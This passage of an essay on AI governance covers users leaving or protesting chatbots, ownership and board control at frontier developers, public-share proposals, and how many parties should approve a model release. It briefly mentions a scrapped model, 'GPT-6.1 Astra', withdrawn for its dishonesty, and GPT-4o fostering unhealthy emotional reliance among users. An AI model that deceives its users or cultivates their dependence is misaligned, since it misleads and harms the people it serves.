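The last row suggests that the average user would have been better off without the two platforms, although the first row on its own would suggest that students benefited greatly from both. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

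Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. About 60 per cent of TikTok's users and 46 per cent of Instagram's put a negative value on having the platform on campus, but many others wanted to keep it. When asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok's users said they would prefer a world without it. The campus-wide shutdown was also less certain than an individual one, because it would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students joined. Participants put the chance of that at about 45 per cent for Instagram, according to the working paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

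The same paper reports a survey closer to the question of model releases. Among iPhone owners, 91 per cent would have preferred Apple to release a new iPhone every other year instead of every year. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. But it shows how people can keep buying each new version of a product and still want its maker to slow down.

Not every popular product is a trap. Only 5 per cent of respondents wanted a world without map apps, which are just as useful to someone whose friends don't have them. A chatbot is probably more like a map app when someone uses it to plan a holiday, and more like Instagram when a student uses it because her classmates do and the teacher grades them against one another. Companies can be trapped too. A translation agency might prefer that no agency used AI but have to adopt it once its competitors use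 it to cut their prices.

### What users can change by leaving or complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Customers mostly rely on exit. Their voice is usually informal, though Facebook once let its users vote on some policies.

Customers can easily switch from one chatbot to another. In a small survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6 per cent of respondents used a single platform. Easy switching gives developers good reason to care about price and quality. But Hirschman pointed out that easy exit can also weaken customers' voice, because those who care most about quality may leave first, while those who complain least stay.

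Users can also influence deployment by complaining, as they did in August 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most people, and within hours thousands of users protested. Some had built their work around the old model and others regarded it as a friend. Many were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice, and one wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the campaign and found that they came from 381 accounts. A fairly small number of vocal customers may therefore have been enough to change OpenAI's decision, although many others could have complained elsewhere or cancelled without complaining.

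On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), it said that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. Buchanan acknowledged that a buyer's dollar can be "lost" if too few other people want the same product for a company to keep making it. He did not think this was like losing an election, since the buyer would never have had the choice if nobody had offered the product. But someone who has organised her work around a model may see little difference between the two.

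Both campaigns asked OpenAI to keep a model available. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, so the customers most attached to the old model may have included some of those it put at risk. Their protest was legitimate, but it pushed for more deployment, and people worried about the model's effects on others had no comparable leverage over the company.

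### The boycott of 2026

Activists launched a campaign called QuitGPT in late January 2026. They objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration agency's use of a hiring tool built on OpenAI's technology, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. The campaign grew rapidly a month later. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and within hours OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon.

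Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before, according to estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13 per cent that Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level. On March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

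The QuitGPT boycott claimed 2.5 million participants, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) noted that this included people who had only promised to stop or shared a post. Even the full number would be less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Epoch AI's surveys found that the share of American adults using Claude each week rose from 3.0 per cent in early March to 4.4 per cent in mid-March, and was 4.3 per cent in early April. Epoch AI cautions that its data can't link the rise to any one event, and its first survey began after the boycott had started growing rapidly.

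By March 3 OpenAI was keeping its "rushed" Pentagon contract but renegotiating it to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans, according to Nolan (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. The timing suggests that the boycott helped, but it was only part of a wider public backlash, and nobody can separate its effect from the rest.

People who left ChatGPT mostly had to choose among companies with similar ties. Ciriello points out in *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing* that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also supply military or intelligence agencies. Switching is even less use to someone who objects to frontier AI itself, since the money she moves from one developer to another would help the second build its next model. In September 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, called for a boycott of the whole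 technology, partly because the companies were taking grave risks without public consent. Such a boycott would keep the money from going to rival developers, but it is hard to organise because, as the social media experiment showed, each person who quits gives up something useful straight away while almost everyone else keeps using it.

### Why no purchase is a vote against release

A customer can add to a developer's revenue by buying its model, but she can't make a purchase that reduces it. If she doesn't buy, the developer earns nothing from her, just as it earns nothing from someone who can't afford the model, prefers a competitor's or has never heard of it.

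Suppose a developer needs 10 million subscribers to make a model profitable and finds them, while 100 million people would like the developer to withhold it. The opponents would win a vote by ten to one, but they would have no effect in the market. Most of them could not even join a boycott, because they have never paid for a model.

Purchases also come too late, because customers decide whether to pay for a model after its developer has decided to offer it. By then, a thief may have copied it or an attacker may have used it. The artist and researcher Anaïs Daly (2026) makes a related point in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, that people choosing among the options on a screen can have a great deal of freedom and still have little influence over who decides what those options are.

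A large customer could threaten to stop buying anything from a developer that releases a model too early. That might work, but only customers who spend a lot have that option, and they often have the most to gain from an early release. Shareholders can vote on some company decisions because they own shares, a right that customers don't get by buying the product.

Buchanan gave the example of a businessman who would put up a billboard if the law allowed it but might vote to ban all billboards. Similarly, a freelance translator might pay $20 a month for a model because her competitors have it, yet vote for a law to delay the next one. The developer's accounts would include her payment but not her support for the delay.

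## Should control follow ownership, and would public shares spread it?

Shareholders, unlike customers, usually elect a company's directors, and the directors choose the managers who decide on releases. People who favor control by owners can cite the developer's property, its investors' money, its staff's knowledge and its legal responsibility.

In most industries, whoever makes a product decides whether to sell it, and a developer builds its model with its own staff and with computers it owns or rents. Its investors lose their money if the model fails. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A developer's staff also understand the model better than outsiders do. The company can be sued for harm it causes, as OpenAI has been in California, and it seems unfair to hold a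 company responsible for other people's decisions.

These are good reasons to let a developer set its prices and choose its products, but they are weaker when a release could seriously harm outsiders. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré pointed out in 1961 that ownership normally comes with a duty not to use a thing harmfully, so owning a model does not determine how much danger a release may impose on others. Investors can lose only what they put in, while people outside the firm could lose their lives. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the staff's knowledge is a reason to let the developer propose releases and carry them out, but not to let it approve them alone. A company can also stay responsible for a decision that someone else had to approve. For example, patients can often sue a drug company over a medicine that a regulator allowed it to sell.

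### Deciding what contracts leave open

Owners also have a claim to make the decisions that nobody foresaw. A contract to supply a model can fix its price and speed, but it can't list everything the model might do. Economists call the power to decide whatever the law and contracts leave open *residual control rights*. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Oliver Hart and John Moore treated this power as the core of ownership and asked who should have it.

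Suppose a start-up could spend $100 million adapting a developer's model for hospitals, and the result would be worth $160 million. The two companies can't write a complete contract beforehand, so they bargain after the start-up has spent the money. If the developer controls the model, it can threaten to withdraw access. An even split would then give each side $80 million, and the start-up would lose $20 million. Expecting that loss, the start-up wouldn't invest. If it controlled the model, it would keep the whole $160 million, so it would invest.

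But the developer would then face the same threat after spending billions on training. Hart and Moore propose giving control to the party whose investment matters most and depends most on having the asset. For a frontier model, that is normally the developer. Their analysis also counts against giving two parties a veto over the same asset, because each could then hold up the other.

This is a serious argument for private control, but it covers only people who invest and bargain, which leaves out a patient whose hospital might suffer a cyberattack. The translator invested years in training, but the theory justifies protecting only investments whose returns depend on the model, and her training paid off better without it.

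### Why one group usually owns a firm

Firms can have owners other than investors. Farmers own many of the dairies that buy their milk, customers own rural electricity cooperatives, and lawyers own law firms. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, tried to explain this pattern in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). He defined owners as the people who have both the right to control a firm and the right to its profits.

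On Hansmann's account, a group that deals with a firm without owning it has to rely on contracts, which protect it poorly if the firm is a monopoly or knows much more than the group does. A group that owns the firm has to supervise the managers, bear the risk and agree on what to do. Ownership tends to go to whichever group's ownership makes the total of these costs lowest.

Much of the explanation is how hard it is for owners to agree. Investors mostly want a higher return, so they have little to argue about. Employees often want different things, since closing an office or automating a department helps some of them and hurts others. Hansmann observed that employee-owned firms do best when the owners do similar work, as the partners in a law firm do.

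A developer owned jointly by investors, users, lab employees and translators would be hard to run. Investors would want revenue, users such as hospitals would want reliable access, and translators might want to delay the next model. Even investors can have conflicting aims. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, but they also sell it computing and compete with it. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they hold a class of shares that generally has no votes.

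Hansmann's theory is a good reason not to divide ownership equally among the four groups, but the groups without ownership may still need protection. Citizens disagree more than the owners of any firm, and that isn't a reason to give control of the state to whichever group agrees most easily. The theory also covers only the costs of people who deal with a firm. It leaves out bystanders, who have to rely on the law or on the goodwill of the people in charge.

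### Promises to consider everyone

Some people would leave ownership as it is but ask managers to serve others as well as the owners. R. Edward Freeman made the classic case for this in *Strategic Management* (1984), defining a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a company's objectives or is affected by its pursuit of them. Freeman thought that managers who looked after customers, employees, suppliers and communities would usually do better for shareholders too.

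Jensen objected in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that nobody can maximise several things at once. A chief executive who answers to several groups could tell shareholders that he delayed a model to protect the public, or tell the public that he released it to serve customers and staff. Since he can defend either choice, nobody can hold him to account for it. Jensen wanted managers to pursue the long-term value of the firm instead, although he recognised that this serves society only if governments deal with monopolies and externalities, both of which frontier AI may involve.

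In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement in which 181 of them promised to deliver value to all their stakeholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who at each one had approved the statement. Of the 48 companies that answered, 47 said their board had not approved it. Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives did not expect the statement to change much, because a major change would normally go to the board. The companies may instead have thought they already treated stakeholders well.

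Bebchuk and Tallarita gave stronger evidence in a later paper with Kobi Kastiel, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021). They examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in American states whose laws let directors consider employees and communities. The directors generally negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little for anyone else.

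OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so the law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce that duty.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware partly answer Jensen. When its directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. That gives them a priority instead of a list of interests to balance. But the mission is still very broad, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI has not published how it decides which matters count as safety and security.

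### Shareholders who care about other people

Shareholders might also choose to protect the public. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling shares in a harmful company with keeping them and voting for change. Selling does little if the buyer cares less about the harm, but voting can do much more, even if shareholders are only slightly altruistic.

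Suppose delaying a model would cost its developer $100 million and spare other people $300 million of harm. A woman who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100, while everyone else would gain about $200 million in total, after subtracting the other shareholders' losses. If she cares about a stranger's dollar only a thousandth as much as her own, she values that gain at about $200,000, so she votes for the delay. A founder with 15 per cent of the shares would lose $15 million. If he is as altruistic as she is, he values everyone else's gain at only about $215,000, so he votes against it.

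Small shareholders may therefore be better judges of a risky release than large ones. But they need to know about the harm and have a vote on the release. American shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers, though their resolutions on business matters are usually advisory. Fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of the people whose money they invest. At most of the leading developers, small shareholders would also lose any vote the founders opposed.

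### Who chooses the directors

| | Who chooses the board | Votes compared with ownership |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The Foundation appoints every director and owned 26% in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three | The founders have 50.1% of general votes and about 10% of the shares |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Shareholders, among whom two founders have a majority | The two had just over half of the votes in 2025, with about 6% of the shares |
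| Meta | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has a majority | He has more than 61% of the votes and 14% of the economic interest |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Shareholders, among whom Elon Musk has a majority | He had roughly 80% to 85% of the votes and 42% of the shares before the share offering |

At Meta, other shareholders have tried to change this. A 2026 resolution, published by the investors' network PRI as *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, asked the company to give every share one vote. It failed with 26.5 per cent of the votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at least two-thirds of everyone else's votes were in favour.

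Musk's position is even more secure. According to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the charter that SpaceX drew up for its 2026 share offering gives each share in his class ten votes. The class also elects 51 per cent of the directors for as long as one such share exists, and only its holders can remove him as chief executive. The Council, whose members include many pension funds, wants companies to give each share one vote, or at least to end unequal voting within seven years of going public.

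Founder control has not necessarily cost investors money. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. But a founder who is good at running a company today may not be in 20 years. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) also points out that Musk could sell most of his shares without weakening his control, so he would lose less money from his own mistakes.

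### The Trust and the Foundation

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate body that is meant to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. Anthropic's, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a single share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board but pays it nothing.

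The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Any four of them can decide how to cast those votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Before its shares began trading on November 19, Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If they did, they would own about 2 per cent of the company and keep their 50.1 per cent of the votes.

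The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to work through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The board also may not have to approve a dangerous release. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring its approval. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

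OpenAI's rules are clearer about releases. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models.

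This is the closest thing to separate ratification at any of the five developers, but the committee is not very independent. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter and Paul Christiano do not. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, and the Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help with oversight, and it does not know whether anyone told the committee about the problems that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

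The Foundation also has money at stake. Its equity in OpenAI was worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If delaying a release reduced OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would have $7 billion less for charity. Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing from a similar delay, so the Trust is better protected against the temptation to approve a release for financial reasons, though its power over releases is less clearly defined.

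Translators and voters don't choose the Foundation's directors or the Trust's trustees, who largely choose their own successors. They may use their power well, but they are accountable to the public mainly through the attorneys general and the courts.

### Public shares that pay an income

In 2026 politicians and executives began to discuss giving Americans a stake in AI companies. OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April, and by July the Financial Times was reporting that Altman had suggested every leading American developer give 5 per cent of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. OpenAI's share would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

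Trump liked the idea of a partnership with the public, saying "it would make 'em rich" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). In June, Fortune (2026) noted that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one.

The published accounts of Altman's plan describe income but do not mention votes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* says the plan stops well short of government control. In Seger and colleagues' terms, it would democratise profits but not governance. A dividend could still do some good by giving the translator a little of what her customers save, but it would come nowhere near replacing her income, and a translator in Brazil would get nothing.

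Public shares that carried votes would not necessarily give the public much control. For example, a company's founders might own 15 of its 100 shares, with ten votes each, while the other 85 shares have one vote each. If a public fund bought 20 of those ordinary shares, it would have 20 of the company's 235 votes, and the founders would have 150.

| | Shares | Votes | Percentage of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
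| Founders | 15 | 150 | 63.8% |
| Public fund | 20 | 20 | 8.5% |
| Other investors | 65 | 65 | 27.7% |
| Total | 100 | 235 | 100% |

The fund owns more of the company than the founders do, but the founders have more than seven times as many votes. Even if the fund bought every ordinary share, it would have only 36 per cent of the votes. The founders' shares would typically become ordinary shares when sold, but the founders could sell five and still have a majority, by 100 votes to 90. The example is close to Meta's position.

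### Public shares that carry control

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes in AI companies as well as income from them. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The tax would apply to companies with $200 million in annual AI sales, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote them to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it.

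Sanders mainly argues that AI rests on the knowledge and creative work of tens of millions of people, who deserve a share of what it earns. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 per cent dividend would pay each American more than $1,000 a year. If Altman's fund took a tenth as much stock from the same companies and paid out at the same rate, each American would get about $100 a year.

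Whether half of the stock would bring control depends on the kind of shares. If the company in the example paid the tax with 100 new ordinary shares, the fund would own half of it but have only 30 per cent of the votes, against the founders' 45 per cent. At Anthropic, the ordinary shares together can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the votes, and their holders have no say over the Trust's four directors. Congress would have to override such arrangements to give the fund control. Even a majority of votes would not let the commission block a particular release, because shareholders don't normally vote on releases. The commission would need seats on the board or a specific right of approval. An early outline of the plan included equal board representation, according to The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*.

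Hart and Moore's argument supports a fair objection that investors could make to the bill. Suppose they expect every $100 they put into a new developer to become $150. If the government will take half of the stock once the company grows, they expect to end up with only $75, so they don't invest. People who want AI to slow down might welcome the lost investment, but it would also protect the large existing developers from new rivals.

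A public owner would also have a conflict of interest. Altman's proposal became public just after the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in such decisions. The conflict grows with the stake. If delaying dangerous models cut the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 1 per cent, the loss would be $70 billion, or about $200 for every American. Commissioners would have to explain that loss to people counting on their dividend, a pressure that a regulator without shares would not face.

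B Cavello of the Aspen Institute raised a different objection, telling Mother Jones that seeking power through part-ownership is "sort of accepting defeat on other forms of regulation". Cavello would rather see publicly accessible AI systems that compete with the big companies. Such systems would give people real alternatives, which matters for the argument from domination, but they would not stop a private developer from releasing a dangerous model.

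A government could separate income from control by taxing AI companies in cash to pay for a dividend and taking a share that carries power but no income, like the one Anthropic's Trust holds. Governments have used such "golden shares" in other industries. In 2025 the United States took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. That share lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, but gives the government no claim on the profits. A similar share in an AI developer could let the president block the release of dangerous models, though the public would control its use only to the extent that voters control the president.

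## How many parties should be able to stop a release?

A government could give a veto over releases to workers' representatives, a users' body and a panel of citizens, as well as to the president. Each extra veto would make it harder to release both dangerous models and useful ones.

### Weighing two kinds of cost

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a way to choose how many people must agree to a decision. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which voting rule a person would want for her group, given two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm that other people's decisions do to her, and decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As more people have to agree, external costs fall and decision costs rise. She should choose the rule with the lowest total cost. The figures below are an invented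 example for a group of five.

| Members who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Here she should choose a majority of three. If the group's decisions could do her ten times as much harm, the total would be 315 with three members, 140 with four and still 200 with five, so she should choose four.

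Decision costs jump when the last member's consent becomes necessary, because a group that needs only four of its five members can ignore one who asks for too much. When all five must agree, each can hold out for most of the gain. If a release would bring benefits of $100 million and each of five parties demands $30 million for its consent, the release fails even though all of them could have gained.

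Frontier AI today resembles the top row, where any one member can act for the group. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with a town where any resident can order repairs to her own street at the taxpayers' expense. The town spends too much on repairs, because each resident gets the whole benefit of her repair and pays only part of the cost. Giving the decision to a single commissioner would be cheaper for most taxpayers. AI developers are more like the residents than the commissioner, since each can release a model, keep the revenue and leave much of the risk to others.

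### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any one party act alone causes problems even when nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several parties who all want what is best for everyone but sometimes misjudge it. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides. The more parties there are, the more likely one of them is far too optimistic.

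Take five parties judging a release whose true value is −1, so that it would do more harm than good. Each party's estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A party wrongly favours the release if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 0.159. The results for the three main rules are:

Any one can release: 1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 58%

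Majority (three, four or five in favour): 2.8% + 0.3% + 0.01% ≈ 3%

Unanimity: 0.159⁵ ≈ 0.01%

With ten parties instead of five, the chance that at least one would release the model rises to 82 per cent.

The same calculation applies in reverse to a release worth +1. Each party has a 0.159 chance of wrongly opposing it, and if release requires unanimity, one mistaken party is enough to stop it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

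| Approvals needed out of five | Chance of allowing a harmful release (−1) | Chance of blocking a beneficial release (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority is the best rule if harmful and beneficial releases are equally common and the two mistakes are equally bad. Raising the requirement from three approvals to four prevents 2.8 more of every hundred harmful releases and blocks 15 more of every hundred beneficial ones. The change is worth making only if a mistaken release is more than about five times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Going from four approvals to five is worth it only if a mistaken release is about 150 times as bad.

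### Shared mistakes and shared interests

These figures assume that the parties make independent mistakes, but all five might rely on the same safety tests. If they all made the same errors, the chance of a harmful release would be 16 per cent under every rule. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be 41 per cent if any one party could approve a release, 11 per cent under majority rule and 1.5 per cent under unanimity. Adding a party to the vote therefore helps much more if it runs its own tests or knows something the others don't.

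Bias does more damage. If the five parties are all developers who would profit from the release, and this raises each one's estimate of its value by 1, a release worth −1 will look neutral to them on average. Each would then approve it half the time, and so would a majority. Giving a veto to one unbiased outsider would cut the chance of approval from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent, but the outsider would also mistakenly block about one beneficial release in six. A biased outsider could block many more, and a competitor might never approve anything.

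A well-meaning party can correct for the curse without a vote, by asking why nobody else has acted. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the value of initiatives varies as much as the errors in estimating it, each of four parties should act only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. If our five parties all used that threshold, a release worth −1 would go out 11 per cent of the time instead of 58, and one worth +1 would still go out 97 per cent of the time. But this depends on every party restraining itself, and a company that expects its competitors to release has a strong reason not to hold back.

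### Releases that nobody can recall

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. He reportedly thought they could do little harm and would be good for hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. It took only one person to do it, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Publishing a model's weights is just as hard to undo, but a refusal to publish them can last as little as a month. If a developer asked the five-member panel every month to approve the same harmful release, and the panel judged it afresh each time, there would be an almost one-in-three chance that a majority would approve it at least once within a year. A single approval would be permanent, even if the panel had refused every other request.

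This is a good reason to require more approvals for open-weight models than for models that stay on a developer's servers. Four out of five seems reasonable if publishing a dangerous model would do, say, 20 times as much harm as holding back a good one. Unanimity would make sense only for models that might cause a catastrophe. The developer could also run the model on its own servers for several months first, so that the panel would have evidence from actual use before it made a permanent decision.

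A hosted model needs fewer approvals if somebody can switch it off quickly. In late 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The proposal is not yet law. A shutdown would work well against a chatbot that turned out to give dangerous advice, but it would come too late if an attacker needed the model only once. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that even a reversible action may do harm before anyone notices the problem.

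### Who gains from a veto

A veto can only block change, so it is most useful to people who don't want change. If a translators' association had a veto over new models, it could protect its members' income by blocking them. Patients hoping that a model would help to find a drug would gain nothing from a veto, because they couldn't use it to overturn another party's refusal to release the model.

Vetoes can also protect developers that want to release a model. In the United States a company may release one unless a law stops it, and a veto can block that law. Wiblin notes that getting rules like California's through Congress would mean overcoming a presidential veto. In Buchanan and Tullock's unanimous group, any member can block whatever requires agreement, which could be a restriction as well as a release. Someone therefore has to decide what happens when the parties can't agree, and that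 decision may matter more than the number of vetoes.

Delaying a release can also cause deaths. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month, and a panel delays it for six months to run more tests. As a result, 6,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. If the tests lower the probability of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, they save 10,000 lives on average and the delay is worthwhile. If they lower it by only 0.01 percentage points, they save 1,000 on average and the delay does more harm than good. The people a delay would save are usually not the people it would kill, and no one in either group knows they are in it.

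A delay can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. OpenAI's *AI policy window* describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help people protect their systems. OpenAI expects open models to come close to today's frontier and become widely available. If a panel holds back a model that finds software flaws, hospitals and banks may have less time to repair their systems before attackers get something similar. Releasing such a model first to the people who maintain important software, as Anthropic did with Mythos, avoids part of this problem.

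### What one company's veto achieves

We have assumed so far that the panel controls every release. If it controlled releases by only one of five developers, the other four could still release models without its approval. In the earlier example, even a panel that never approved anything would then reduce the chance of a harmful release only from 58 per cent to 50 per cent.

That figure applies to dangers that any developer's model would create, such as making cyberattacks easier. A veto over one company is much more effective against faults in that company's own model. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, its customers avoided that model's dishonesty regardless of what Google did. A veto can also delay the shared dangers if the company is well ahead of its rivals.

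How much time there is to decide on a release depends partly on how rivals keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay about the same. This is an informed estimate, not a measurement, but it weakens the common argument that any American delay gives China the lead. This reasoning applies less to limits on training, which ChinaTalk expects would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

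### Pacing as a stag hunt

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies to control the pace of development together, and the United States to seek an agreement with China. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman soon added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies could begin without a waiver or a new law.

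Developers might all want to slow down and still not do it. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) explain this in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* with a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts. But any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag would escape. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead a company gets by racing on. The table shows one developer's payoffs in invented units.

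| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

The developer does best by copying its rival. It should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If four rivals must all slow down, even 90 per cent confidence in each is not quite enough, because the chance that all four will do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Companies that all prefer a slowdown may therefore race because they don't trust one another.

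Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need assurance more than coercion. Someone has to check that each company is keeping its word, and the other companies have to trust whoever does the checking. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government, so they propose a global citizens' assembly as a more credible witness.

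The argument depends on racing alone being worth 3, as in the table. If it were worth 5, each developer would race whatever its rival did, and assurance would not help. Governments may see the contest that way. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". It also describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the result depends on how the players see the contest. In one case, both sides would rather pause but fear being cheated, much like the hunters. In another, the leader pauses and the other side speeds up to catch it. The column places Amodei's essay in the second case, because he expects China to keep going and wants export controls to hold it back.

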